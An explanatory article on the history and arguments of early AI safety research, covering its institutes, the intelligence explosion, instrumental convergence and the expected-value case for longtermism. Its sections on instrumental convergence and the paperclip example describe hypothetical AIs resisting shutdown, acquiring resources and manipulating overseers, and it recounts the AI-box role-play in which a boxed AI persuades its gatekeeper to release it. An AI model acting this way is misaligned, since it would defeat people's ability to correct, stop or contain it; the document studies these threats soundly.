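# How early AI safety researchers justified working on unpopular long-term problems

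## Who worked on the risks of advanced AI before it was a recognised field?

Early AI safety research took shape between about 2000 and 2016, when a small group of researchers, philosophers and donors argued that artificial intelligence far more capable than any then in existence could endanger humanity, and that somebody should study the danger before the technology arrived. Most academic AI researchers ignored or dismissed the idea. The group worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all human intellectual work, and even more about what might follow it. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, used the word "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He also supplied the term "existential risk" for the worst outcomes, defining it in 2002 as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent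 life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition includes futures in which people survive but never recover their prospects.

### Warnings before there was a group

People have worried about advanced AI for nearly as long as computers have existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said.

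Norbert Wiener, known for his book on control and communication in animals and machines, based the worry on programs that already existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned from records of past games and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Such machines also worked faster than people could follow, so an operator might understand what had gone wrong only when it was too late to intervene. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. With a machine of this kind, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

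In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that later AI safety researchers would treat as central. A machine that could surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A writer for Gizmodo observed that people who quote this passage almost always omit that condition. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. By 1970 he was also calling for an association to consider its implications, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

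The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea and made it much darker in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, named human extinction as one possible result, and doubted that anybody could keep such a machine confined. If jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house, he argued, within a few years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

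None of these early writers ran a research programme on the subject. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a chronology of their arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) describes ideas that changed gradually as they passed from person to person, including novelists. From 1991, many of these ideas circulated on the extropians mailing list, an internet discussion group where, by Muehlhauser's account, people first aired ideas that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public.

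### The institutes and the people around them

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. They meant to build advanced AI, not to warn against it. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, gives SIAI's stated mission on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

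Yudkowsky saw the danger even then. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts his default scenario, in which the first AI able to rewrite itself would gain nearly absolute physical power over the world, and everything would depend on how it used that power. At first he thought good design could solve the problem. One of his proposals, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the machine act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes then agreed. He left open how much agreement would be enough.

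The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was set up to build AI but turned to studying its dangers. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and began working on the risks there, and its official mission changed in 2007, but Burden finds it unclear exactly when the original ambition was dropped. Yudkowsky, its founder, began as an enthusiast and became alarmed through his own reasoning. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the new aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. In January 2013, after selling the "Singularity" name and its annual conference, SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

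Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in November 2005 and gave the subject a place at a university. AI was only one of the topics its staff wrote about in connection with humanity's long-term prospects. Others included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, human enhancement and some obscure puzzles in probability.

In February 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum that drew readers to these questions indirectly. He seeded it with posts he had written for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and much of the forum concerned errors of reasoning and how to avoid them. In its review of 2009, SIAI described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

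Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, was a second source of recruits and money. FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the FHI philosopher Toby Ord had founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, listed the movement's four focus areas as poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future (which included AI risk) and the growth of the movement.

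In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gathered more than a decade of these arguments into one book. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and newspapers covered it. Burden says only that the publicity may have contributed to the later rise in research and funding. That caution seems right, because progress in machine learning alone would have made people take AI more seriously. From 2012, faster hardware had let researchers train much larger neural networks, with striking results in image recognition and games.

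This work involved very few people and very little money. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists two research institutes with some claim to the subject in 2005, SIAI and the newly opened FHI, and the same two in 2010. By the end of 2014 its entries show about seven, several of which treated AI as one danger among many. The number of institutes is only a rough guide to the number of people, and these institutes were small. In 2011 SIAI's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Early funding came largely from a few rich individuals, chiefly the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. SIAI's Canadian prize, which Shane Legg won before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was worth $10,000. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for a single round of AI safety grants, and the funder Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million.

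### Three ideas behind the worry

A simple calculation illustrates the **intelligence explosion**. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs one year for the next design, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so every later generation arrives within four years of the start. This depends on the assumption that improvements do not get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them. If each step is twice as hard as the last, each takes two years, and the machines' speed doubles at a steady rate instead of running away. In a long exchange of blog posts at the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over how fast such a process could go.

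Bostrom's **orthogonality thesis** holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. By intelligence he meant "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning", which doesn't include wisdom or kindness. A chess program with the sign of its score reversed, for example, will search just as deeply for ways to lose. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also used chess programs to argue that a machine could reshape the world according to its preferences without being conscious. The thesis is a reason to doubt that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to be good, but it doesn't estimate how likely a bad goal is.

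The third idea, which Bostrom named **instrumental convergence**, goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The idea is that some subgoals are useful whatever the final goal may be. For example, a program whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would yield more digits. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off and to resist any engineer who wants it to do something else, because either would stop the calculation. These drives would arise without anyone programming them in. Omohundro's list also included self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

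Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Capping the number does not obviously help. A system told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down safely can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting with ever more equipment. An off switch also creates problems. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI later studied what happens when designers assign a value to being shut down. If the value is too low, the machine resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine has a reason to make people press the button. According to Burden, a machine designed to be indifferent does best by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown in all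 but the best outcomes.

These arguments all assume a machine that chooses whatever action scores highest in expectation on a fixed measure of success, though their readers did not always notice this. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and it remains unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would have to.

### Why the work had a bad name

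AI researchers had heard confident predictions about thinking machines before. Good had thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's remark that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. To a scientist who had lived through the earlier promises, a warning about superintelligence sounded much like another such promise, since it also rested on the assumption that the machines were coming.

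Associations with science fiction and transhumanism did not help the subject's reputation. The scenario was familiar from films such as *The Terminator* and from novels. The 1977 thriller *The Adolescence of P-1* features a self-improving program that seeks resources, protects itself and fakes its own death, behaviour close to the drives Omohundro described three decades later. Many of the people involved were also transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called SIAI's first Singularity Summit, held in 2006, a coming-out party for transhumanism. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to civilisation very seriously, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

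Burden, who is sympathetic to the field, calls that scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the claims Rees had in mind rested on neither a formal framework nor observations. This lack of support was probably the most serious handicap. Nobody had a system on which to test whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, and before 2014 the work was largely theoretical. The closest thing to an experiment was a role-play in which Yudkowsky, in 2002 and 2005, played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded in the first three games. That is some evidence against the flat claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, but three games against volunteers, one of whom, Carl Shulman, later wrote papers with Yudkowsky, would not have persuaded a computer science department.

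### Timeline to 2016

Most of these dates come from the *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing gives his radio talk |
| 1960 | Wiener publishes his warning in *Science* |
| 1965 | Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 1993 | Vinge popularises the "singularity" |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found SIAI |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes the paperclip thought experiment |
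| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2008 | Omohundro publishes *The Basic AI Drives*; Hanson and Yudkowsky hold their debate |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2013 | SIAI becomes MIRI; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launches |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; the Future of Life Institute starts work; *Superintelligence* appears |
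| 2015 | AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico and sign an open letter; Musk funds the first large grant round; OpenAI launches |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority; "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears; Stuart Russell opens a centre for the subject at Berkeley |

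## Why did they think the stakes justified work on so uncertain a danger?

Nobody in 2003 could show that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, or that one would ever exist. The early researchers argued that this was no reason to wait, because so much was at stake that even a modest chance of affecting the outcome outweighed most other things a person could do. This reasoning comes from ordinary decision theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this method, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has the same "expected value" as saving a hundred for certain. Much of the dispute is about whether the method still makes sense when the worth of an outcome is astronomically large.

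### Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what is lost by delaying space settlement. Stars are burning and nobody is using their energy, so he estimated how many lives that energy could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. If a future civilisation could draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17 per second, the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it would then lose about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, he also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

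Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that extinction would lose the whole future and delay only part of it. Suppose the future could last a billion years and every year is worth the same. A delay of ten million years would lose a hundredth of the total, which is as much as cutting existential risk by one percentage point would gain. Bostrom put the equivalent delay at "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. The delays anybody could realistically cause or prevent last only years or decades.

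This result depends on counting distant lives in full. Bostrom thought it would still hold with some discounting of future goods, but only if the discount was tiny. At a steady 1 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only about a hundred times as much as the coming year, and delaying everything by a year loses about 1 per cent of the total. Cutting risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of one year instead of ten million. An economist who routinely discounts the future could therefore accept all of Bostrom's astronomy and still reject his conclusion. This does not refute Bostrom on his own terms, since utilitarians commonly refuse to discount well-being just because it comes later.

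According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers have mostly used his title to mean the loss if humanity never expands at all, rather than his original meaning, the loss from expanding late.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the same argument without assuming space travel or simulated minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^8 lives in expectation, which Bostrom described as "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". The philosopher David Thorstad quoted the passage at the start of a much later critique, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad disputes the quantities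 Bostrom multiplied.

### From the far future to AI

Bostrom's conclusion applies to asteroids and engineered plagues as much as to AI. It is also limited to preventing catastrophe, though there might be other ways to improve the long-run future. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who joined FHI in 2013, made the argument more general.

In his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that the expected value of the future is astronomically great because humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. He also argued that some present actions would be expected to change the course of that future by an amount that isn't ridiculously small, and he was willing to count an improvement of one millionth. He concluded that what matters most in expectation is to do what is best for the general path along which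 our descendants develop, and he counted any valuable successors, human or not, as descendants. He was only ranking consequences, and did not try to say how much anyone must sacrifice for those descendants.

Beckstead made four assumptions to put a value on a long future: a good period adds to the value of history, it adds the same amount whatever happens in other periods, it counts equally whenever it comes, and a gamble is worth its expected value, with no extra penalty for risk. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an early outline of his thesis, conceded that if assumptions of this kind are significantly relaxed, the far future matters much less and priorities such as health in poor countries become more pressing.

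The thesis is weaker than its title in two other ways. First, preventing extinction is only one of the "trajectory changes" that interested Beckstead. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might also improve everything that follows, as might creating a well-designed institution that lasts, as the US Constitution has. Such changes would be smaller but perhaps easier to bring about. Second, he wrote, "I don't have great confidence in my thesis," but added that he thought most thoughtful people gave it less credence than they should.

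Muehlhauser made the connection with AI in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, which he published on MIRI's website in 2013. Its main text is informal, but a footnote sets the argument out in five numbered steps:

1. Roughly speaking, humanity's future is the only thing that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
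4. Research on Friendly AI is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Beckstead suggested this wording without necessarily endorsing it. Muehlhauser relied on Beckstead's thesis for the first step and on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then still unpublished, for most of the second. He compared humanity to people launching a probe at solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. What they do on Earth will affect those systems only if it changes what is in the probe. In this analogy, superintelligence is the probe, and the values its designers put into it would override every other trend. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive unless a global catastrophe stopped scientific progress first.

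Muehlhauser, who directed the institute that did this research, publicly called the fourth step, which concerned the research's usefulness, the most dubious and least explored part of the argument. Somebody who accepts the first three steps might still do better to study strategy, improve technological forecasting, strengthen science in general, or even support ordinary charity. He imagined a programme against iodine deficiency in India that produced thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, who then helped humanity through a dangerous century. He didn't believe this would happen, but nothing in the first three steps rules it out.

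MIRI's 2014 profile for a book on effective altruism shows less of this caution. In it, MIRI argues first that future people will vastly outnumber present ones, then that smarter-than-human AI is humanity's greatest point of leverage on their lives, and finally that the research is tractable, urgent and uncrowded. The fourth step depends on those last claims about the state of the research, which an estimate of the number of future people cannot settle.

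### The case that needs no far future

A much simpler argument is that if advanced AI has a moderate chance of killing everyone within the lifetime of people alive today, those people have the same sort of reason to prevent it as they have to prevent a pandemic, whatever they think about future generations.

In 2003 Bostrom also worked out the case for somebody who cares only about existing people. About six billion people were alive, and each would lose an average of forty years, so extinction would destroy 240 billion years of life. Each percentage point of risk therefore meant an expected loss of 2.4 billion years of life, as much as the early deaths of sixty million people. Bostrom put extinction in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that such a person should regard reducing the risk as "very important but not completely dominating". Where they should work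 would depend on where they could contribute most.

Bostrom added that advanced technology might also halt ageing, and he thought it unreasonable to give this less than about a 1 per cent chance of happening in time for some people then alive. Those people would want the technology to arrive soon as well as safely. Roughly one person in a hundred dies each year, so if safe superintelligence would end death from old age, a year's delay would lose about as many lives in the present generation as one percentage point of extinction risk. In his main argument, avoiding that percentage point of risk was worth a delay of ten million years. If only people now alive count, there is still a strong reason to prevent catastrophe, but most of the reason to accept delay disappears.

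Beckstead deliberately based his argument on the far future, and MIRI's profile put future people first. Yudkowsky's argument combined a high probability of danger with an astronomical payoff. In January 2014 he recorded a conversation about existential risk with Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he put the danger from AI at more than 50 per cent. He also thought that if things went well, most of the value ever to exist would come from around other stars.

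None of these texts argues mainly from the danger to people already alive, although that argument would require outsiders to accept the fewest assumptions. The expected dates may partly explain this. MIRI's profile cited surveys of AI scientists and its own estimates, which put smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the twenty-first century "if not sooner". A reader who was 40 in 2014 would be 76 by 2050, and on that forecast many of the people in danger had not yet been born.

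### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Yudkowsky himself named the best-known difficulty with this kind of reasoning, **Pascal's mugging**. A stranger says he will use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people unless you give him five dollars. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is a trillion lives. If you become more sceptical, he can name a larger number. Anybody who follows expected value strictly has to pay him, and has to pay anyone else who makes the same threat.

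Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point looks uncomfortably similar. Karnofsky would not fund the work on a tiny chance alone, and in the 2014 conversation he complained that his arguments with MIRI's supporters always ended with "yeah, but if there's even a chance…". He objected especially to people who had no idea whether something would happen and concluded that they must give it at least one chance in a thousand. Muehlhauser mentioned a donor who had given money because of a back-of-the-envelope calculation that Anna Salamon presented at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He said Salamon no longer considered the calculation robust.

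Yudkowsky agreed with Karnofsky on the main point, and rested his own case on the danger being likely. He had tried to explain to people what was wrong with inventing a minimum probability, and had asked at least one prominent supporter to stop making low-probability arguments. He stated "for the historical record" that he had coined "Pascal's mugging" as the name for something people should not do.

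But supporters who argued the other way had some excuse. *Astronomical Waste* claims that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. Karnofsky thought the paper had misled people because it reached a conclusion about priorities without accounting for how much others were already doing. Yudkowsky reread it over the lunch break and found nothing wrong in it, but agreed that they would all now wish Bostrom had added a caveat that the argument does not establish that charities devoted to existential risk are the best way to reduce it.

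Even if a catastrophe is likely, one person's chance of preventing it can be tiny, so showing that the danger is likely answers only part of the objection. Suppose that ten thousand careers would together cut the risk by one percentage point. Each career then cuts it by one in a million, which sounds like Pascal's mugging, an argument that uses a huge payoff to justify acting on a tiny probability. But with six billion people alive, each career saves six thousand lives in expectation, without counting future generations. People also accept small chances of making a difference when they vote or help draft a building code, and few would call them irrational. However, the one-percentage-point figure is invented, and in 2014 nobody had a good way to measure the real effect.

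Karnofsky proposed treating well-supported and speculative estimates differently. He didn't want a speculative picture of the world to win against an equally plausible one "just because the made-up number in it is bigger", so he preferred to give each picture some share of the resources. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its holder one dollar and has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million. On average, each ticket does ten dollars of harm for every dollar it pays, but a society that ignores small probabilities will keep buying them. Karnofsky rejected the example because its odds are known exactly, and he meant his rule for cases where they are not. That seems the right reply, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend when the odds are unknown and the disaster may be real.

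Beckstead thought the theoretical problem was unsolved. If you always accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a large enough increase in the prize, a thousand swaps that each cut your chance by 1 per cent will turn a certain win into about one chance in 23,000. Continuing this way leads to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finite one. But if you refuse to swap at some point, you turn down an enormous improvement to avoid a trivial extra risk. He found that rejecting fanaticism contradicts other principles that seem obvious, offered no solution, and recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

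### People who may never exist

Many people have a more basic objection, which is that failing to create somebody harms nobody. In their view, human extinction would be terrible for the people who die, but the 10^16 people who never come to exist cannot lose anything. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and if it is right, the astronomical numbers are irrelevant to the argument.

In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview published by Muehlhauser (2013), Beckstead distinguished two views about "extra" people, whose existence depends on our choices. The strict view gives them no weight, while the moderate view gives them less weight than others. He argued that the strict view makes extinction hardly matter except for its effect on those already alive. He said one can doubt that the far future is overwhelmingly important without going nearly that far.

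Beckstead tested the moderate version on a choice between two public health programmes. One would protect toddlers alive today from a disease, and the other would protect a greater number of toddlers who will be born in a few years. Which children are born may depend on which programme we choose, so the later ones count as extra people. If extra people have little weight, we should choose the first programme, which Beckstead found hard to believe. His conclusion would stand even if the moderate view were right. If a future life counted for only a hundredth of a present one, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would still count as much as 10^14 present ones. Of the views about extra people that he considered, Beckstead thought only the strict one could plausibly defeat his case.

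A reader who firmly holds the strict view may accept what it implies about extinction, and no experiment can settle the matter. Muehlhauser had changed his mind partly because many physicists think that past, present and future are equally real, which would mean that future people exist just as much as we do. Beckstead agreed about the physics but thought it counted against only one version of the view, the one that singles out people who are alive now. He pointed out that even a defender of that version can use "now" in the loose everyday sense, as we do when we talk about the current population of the world.

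On another view, creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen argued in *What does the future ask of us?* that, with a further assumption, this view too can make the long-run future overwhelmingly important. But it changes what people should work on, because it gives them a strong reason to prevent futures full of misery and no reason to prevent extinction just so that more happy people can exist.

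Karnofsky raised a different doubt about the numbers. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, the dirt being the suffering that exists today. He would very much like the dirt cleaned off. He would also like the painting to be larger, but only up to a point. A happy civilisation of any enormous size might be worth three times as much as one of seven billion, rather than billions of times as much. On that view extinction is still a disaster, but it no longer outweighs everything else.

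Beckstead also answered this in his thesis. In one of his examples, world leaders are about to build a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the benefit of future generations. Scientists then discover that a great many people with wonderful lives once lived in a part of the universe that we can never reach. If additional good lives matter less when there have already been plenty, the leaders should now care less about the asteroids, which seems absurd. Beckstead suspected that the painting intuition comes from a known bias towards proportions. In one experiment, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. But the asteroid example does not refute Karnofsky's view, because he could care about how large our own civilisation becomes without counting distant strangers towards the total.

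In the same interview, Beckstead worried that he had listed the ways intuition fails without listing the ways moral theory fails. He said that correcting our intuitions is like patching software we don't understand, and that most attempts at innovation go wrong. He also thought that someone who mostly accepts his thesis might still be right not to put too much effort into a single concern. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later took a bolder position in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which named Bostrom and Beckstead as precedents and claimed to reach a similar conclusion from a much broader set of moral and empirical views.

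### How long the risk has to stay low

Thorstad's critique lowers the estimated value of preventing extinction even if the moral assumptions are correct. Preventing extinction in this century secures the distant future only if nothing else destroys it later, and to last a billion years, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. Thorstad began his series with this problem of cumulative risk.

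The effect on Bostrom's sum can be calculated by keeping his billion people, each of whom lives for a century, and cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If the risk in every later century is r, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 1/r centuries, including the present one.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives saved in expectation |
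|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 100 |

A constant risk of 10 per cent per century makes Bostrom's answer a million times smaller. To have an even chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity would need an average risk of about one in fourteen million per century. This is a problem for people who think the world is dangerous, because the higher they expect the risk to stay, the less they gain by surviving this century. Beckstead reported that some who had studied the question put the chance of a civilisation-destroying catastrophe in the next century above 10 per cent.

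The natural reply is that the danger is temporary. Beckstead quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. Early AI safety researchers had a particular reason to believe something like this, because they expected superintelligence to be so powerful that a well-designed one could protect its civilisation from later threats. MIRI's profile described goods that would endure for billions of years. If they were right, the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the last.

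But this reply adds the large new premise that superintelligence, besides being possible and dangerous, would, if all goes well, bring the risk down to almost nothing and keep it there for millions of centuries. Nobody had evidence for that beyond the same theoretical picture that predicted the danger. Without the premise, the stakes are smaller but still large. At a risk of 10 per cent per century and with a steady population, humanity can expect about ten centuries if it survives this one, so the future is worth roughly ten times the present generation. Somebody who accepted that figure would have good reason to spend money on reducing a substantial risk from AI, and would want to know, as with any other cause, how much of the risk the money could remove.

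## Why did they think a few more researchers could make a difference?

A large danger is a reason to act, but one more dollar or researcher may achieve nothing if thousands of people are already working on the problem or if nothing useful can be done. Effective altruists therefore judged every problem on its importance (how much good solving it would do), its neglectedness (how few resources others already devote to it) and its tractability (how far extra effort advances it). AI risk looked exceptionally important and neglected, but its tractability was much harder to establish.

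Holden Karnofsky worked out the criteria in about 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which grew into Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, adopted the criteria and tried to put numbers on them. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the framework began at Coefficient Giving, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at FHI. Numbers help people avoid counting one advantage twice, which can happen in the informal version. For instance, if hardly anybody has studied a disease, it seems neglected, and it may also seem tractable because so many treatments remain untried.

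### The value of the next dollar

Much of the mathematics came from FHI, including Owen Cotton-Barratt's work there. His *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) tried to value research when nobody knows how much work it will take. He found that the benefit of a little extra investment is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total invested so far, and k measures how promising further work looks. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these three criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they were robust. The evidence is fairly weak, because most models with diminishing returns will contain terms for the size of the benefit and for past investment, and a constant for everything else.

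The commonly used version splits the value of an extra dollar into three fractions. People usually credit it to Cotton-Barratt, though his 2014 essay words the idea differently. 80,000 Hours acknowledged his work in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

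Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved. Tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar. When you multiply the three, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The formula is therefore true by definition, and people can be misled only by the numbers they put into it.

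Suppose a donor can give $1 million to a field that spends $5 million a year or to one that spends $5 billion. Solving either problem would be worth $10 billion, and doubling either field's resources would solve 1 per cent of its problem. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling achieves as much as the one before but costs twice as much. The share of the problem that the donor's million solves is then 1 per cent times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new spending to old.

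| | Field spending $5 million | Field spending $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in resources | 20 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.26 per cent | 0.00029 per cent |
| Good done | $26 million | $29,000 |

The same gift does about 900 times as much good in the small field. The ratio is slightly below 1,000 because a million dollars uses up some of the small field's best opportunities. Both field sizes are plausible. Cotton-Barratt used $5 billion as a rough figure for the world's yearly spending on nuclear fusion research, and the early AI safety field had close to $5 million in 2015.

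The large field's problem would have to be about 900 times as important or as tractable to make up for the field's size. Spending can easily differ by this much. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. Its scoring tables cover a millionfold range in spending, from $100,000 to $100 billion a year, but only a ten-thousandfold range in tractability. Importance can also vary enormously, and anyone who accepted Bostrom's numbers for the far future would rate AI risk as very important.

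80,000 Hours does not fully trust its scores. They imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, and 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the true differences are that large. A very high score may be the result of a mistake. People can also raise a problem's score by defining it narrowly, since "malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" if malaria is one of the best health problems to work on.

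### Why returns might be logarithmic

The 900-fold advantage depends on the assumption about returns. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt derived this assumption by treating a research field as a collection of unrelated problems, some easy and some very hard. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If researchers take the easy ones first, the first ten solutions cost $10 million altogether, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much. The derivation works if hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and if no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

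In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt also gave evidence from real fields. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States had grown roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries followed the same pattern. These examples make the rule plausible for established sciences. But Cotton-Barratt doubted that researchers running out of easy discoveries fully explained the drug figures, and he asked readers for cases where the rule fails.

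One exception Cotton-Barratt expected was the very beginning of a field, where returns may be higher than the rule implies. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Early AI safety research was a new field. If the donor's two fields both followed the same square-root curve, the million dollars would do about 30 times as much in the small field, instead of 900 times. Neglectedness would still be a large advantage, but a moderate difference in tractability could cancel it. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress, so the factor of 30 only illustrates how much the result depends on the shape of the curve.

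Fixed costs are a more serious problem. A half-built $100 million telescope produces no discoveries, and a donor who gives the first million achieves nothing unless others supply the rest. In such cases a neglected project may be a worse choice than one that already has most of its money. Safe AI could have a similar threshold. If a machine's goals have to be right in every important respect, a theory that gets nine-tenths of them right might save nobody, and it is hard to say what solving 10 per cent of the problem would mean. Partial work could still help if later researchers could complete it.

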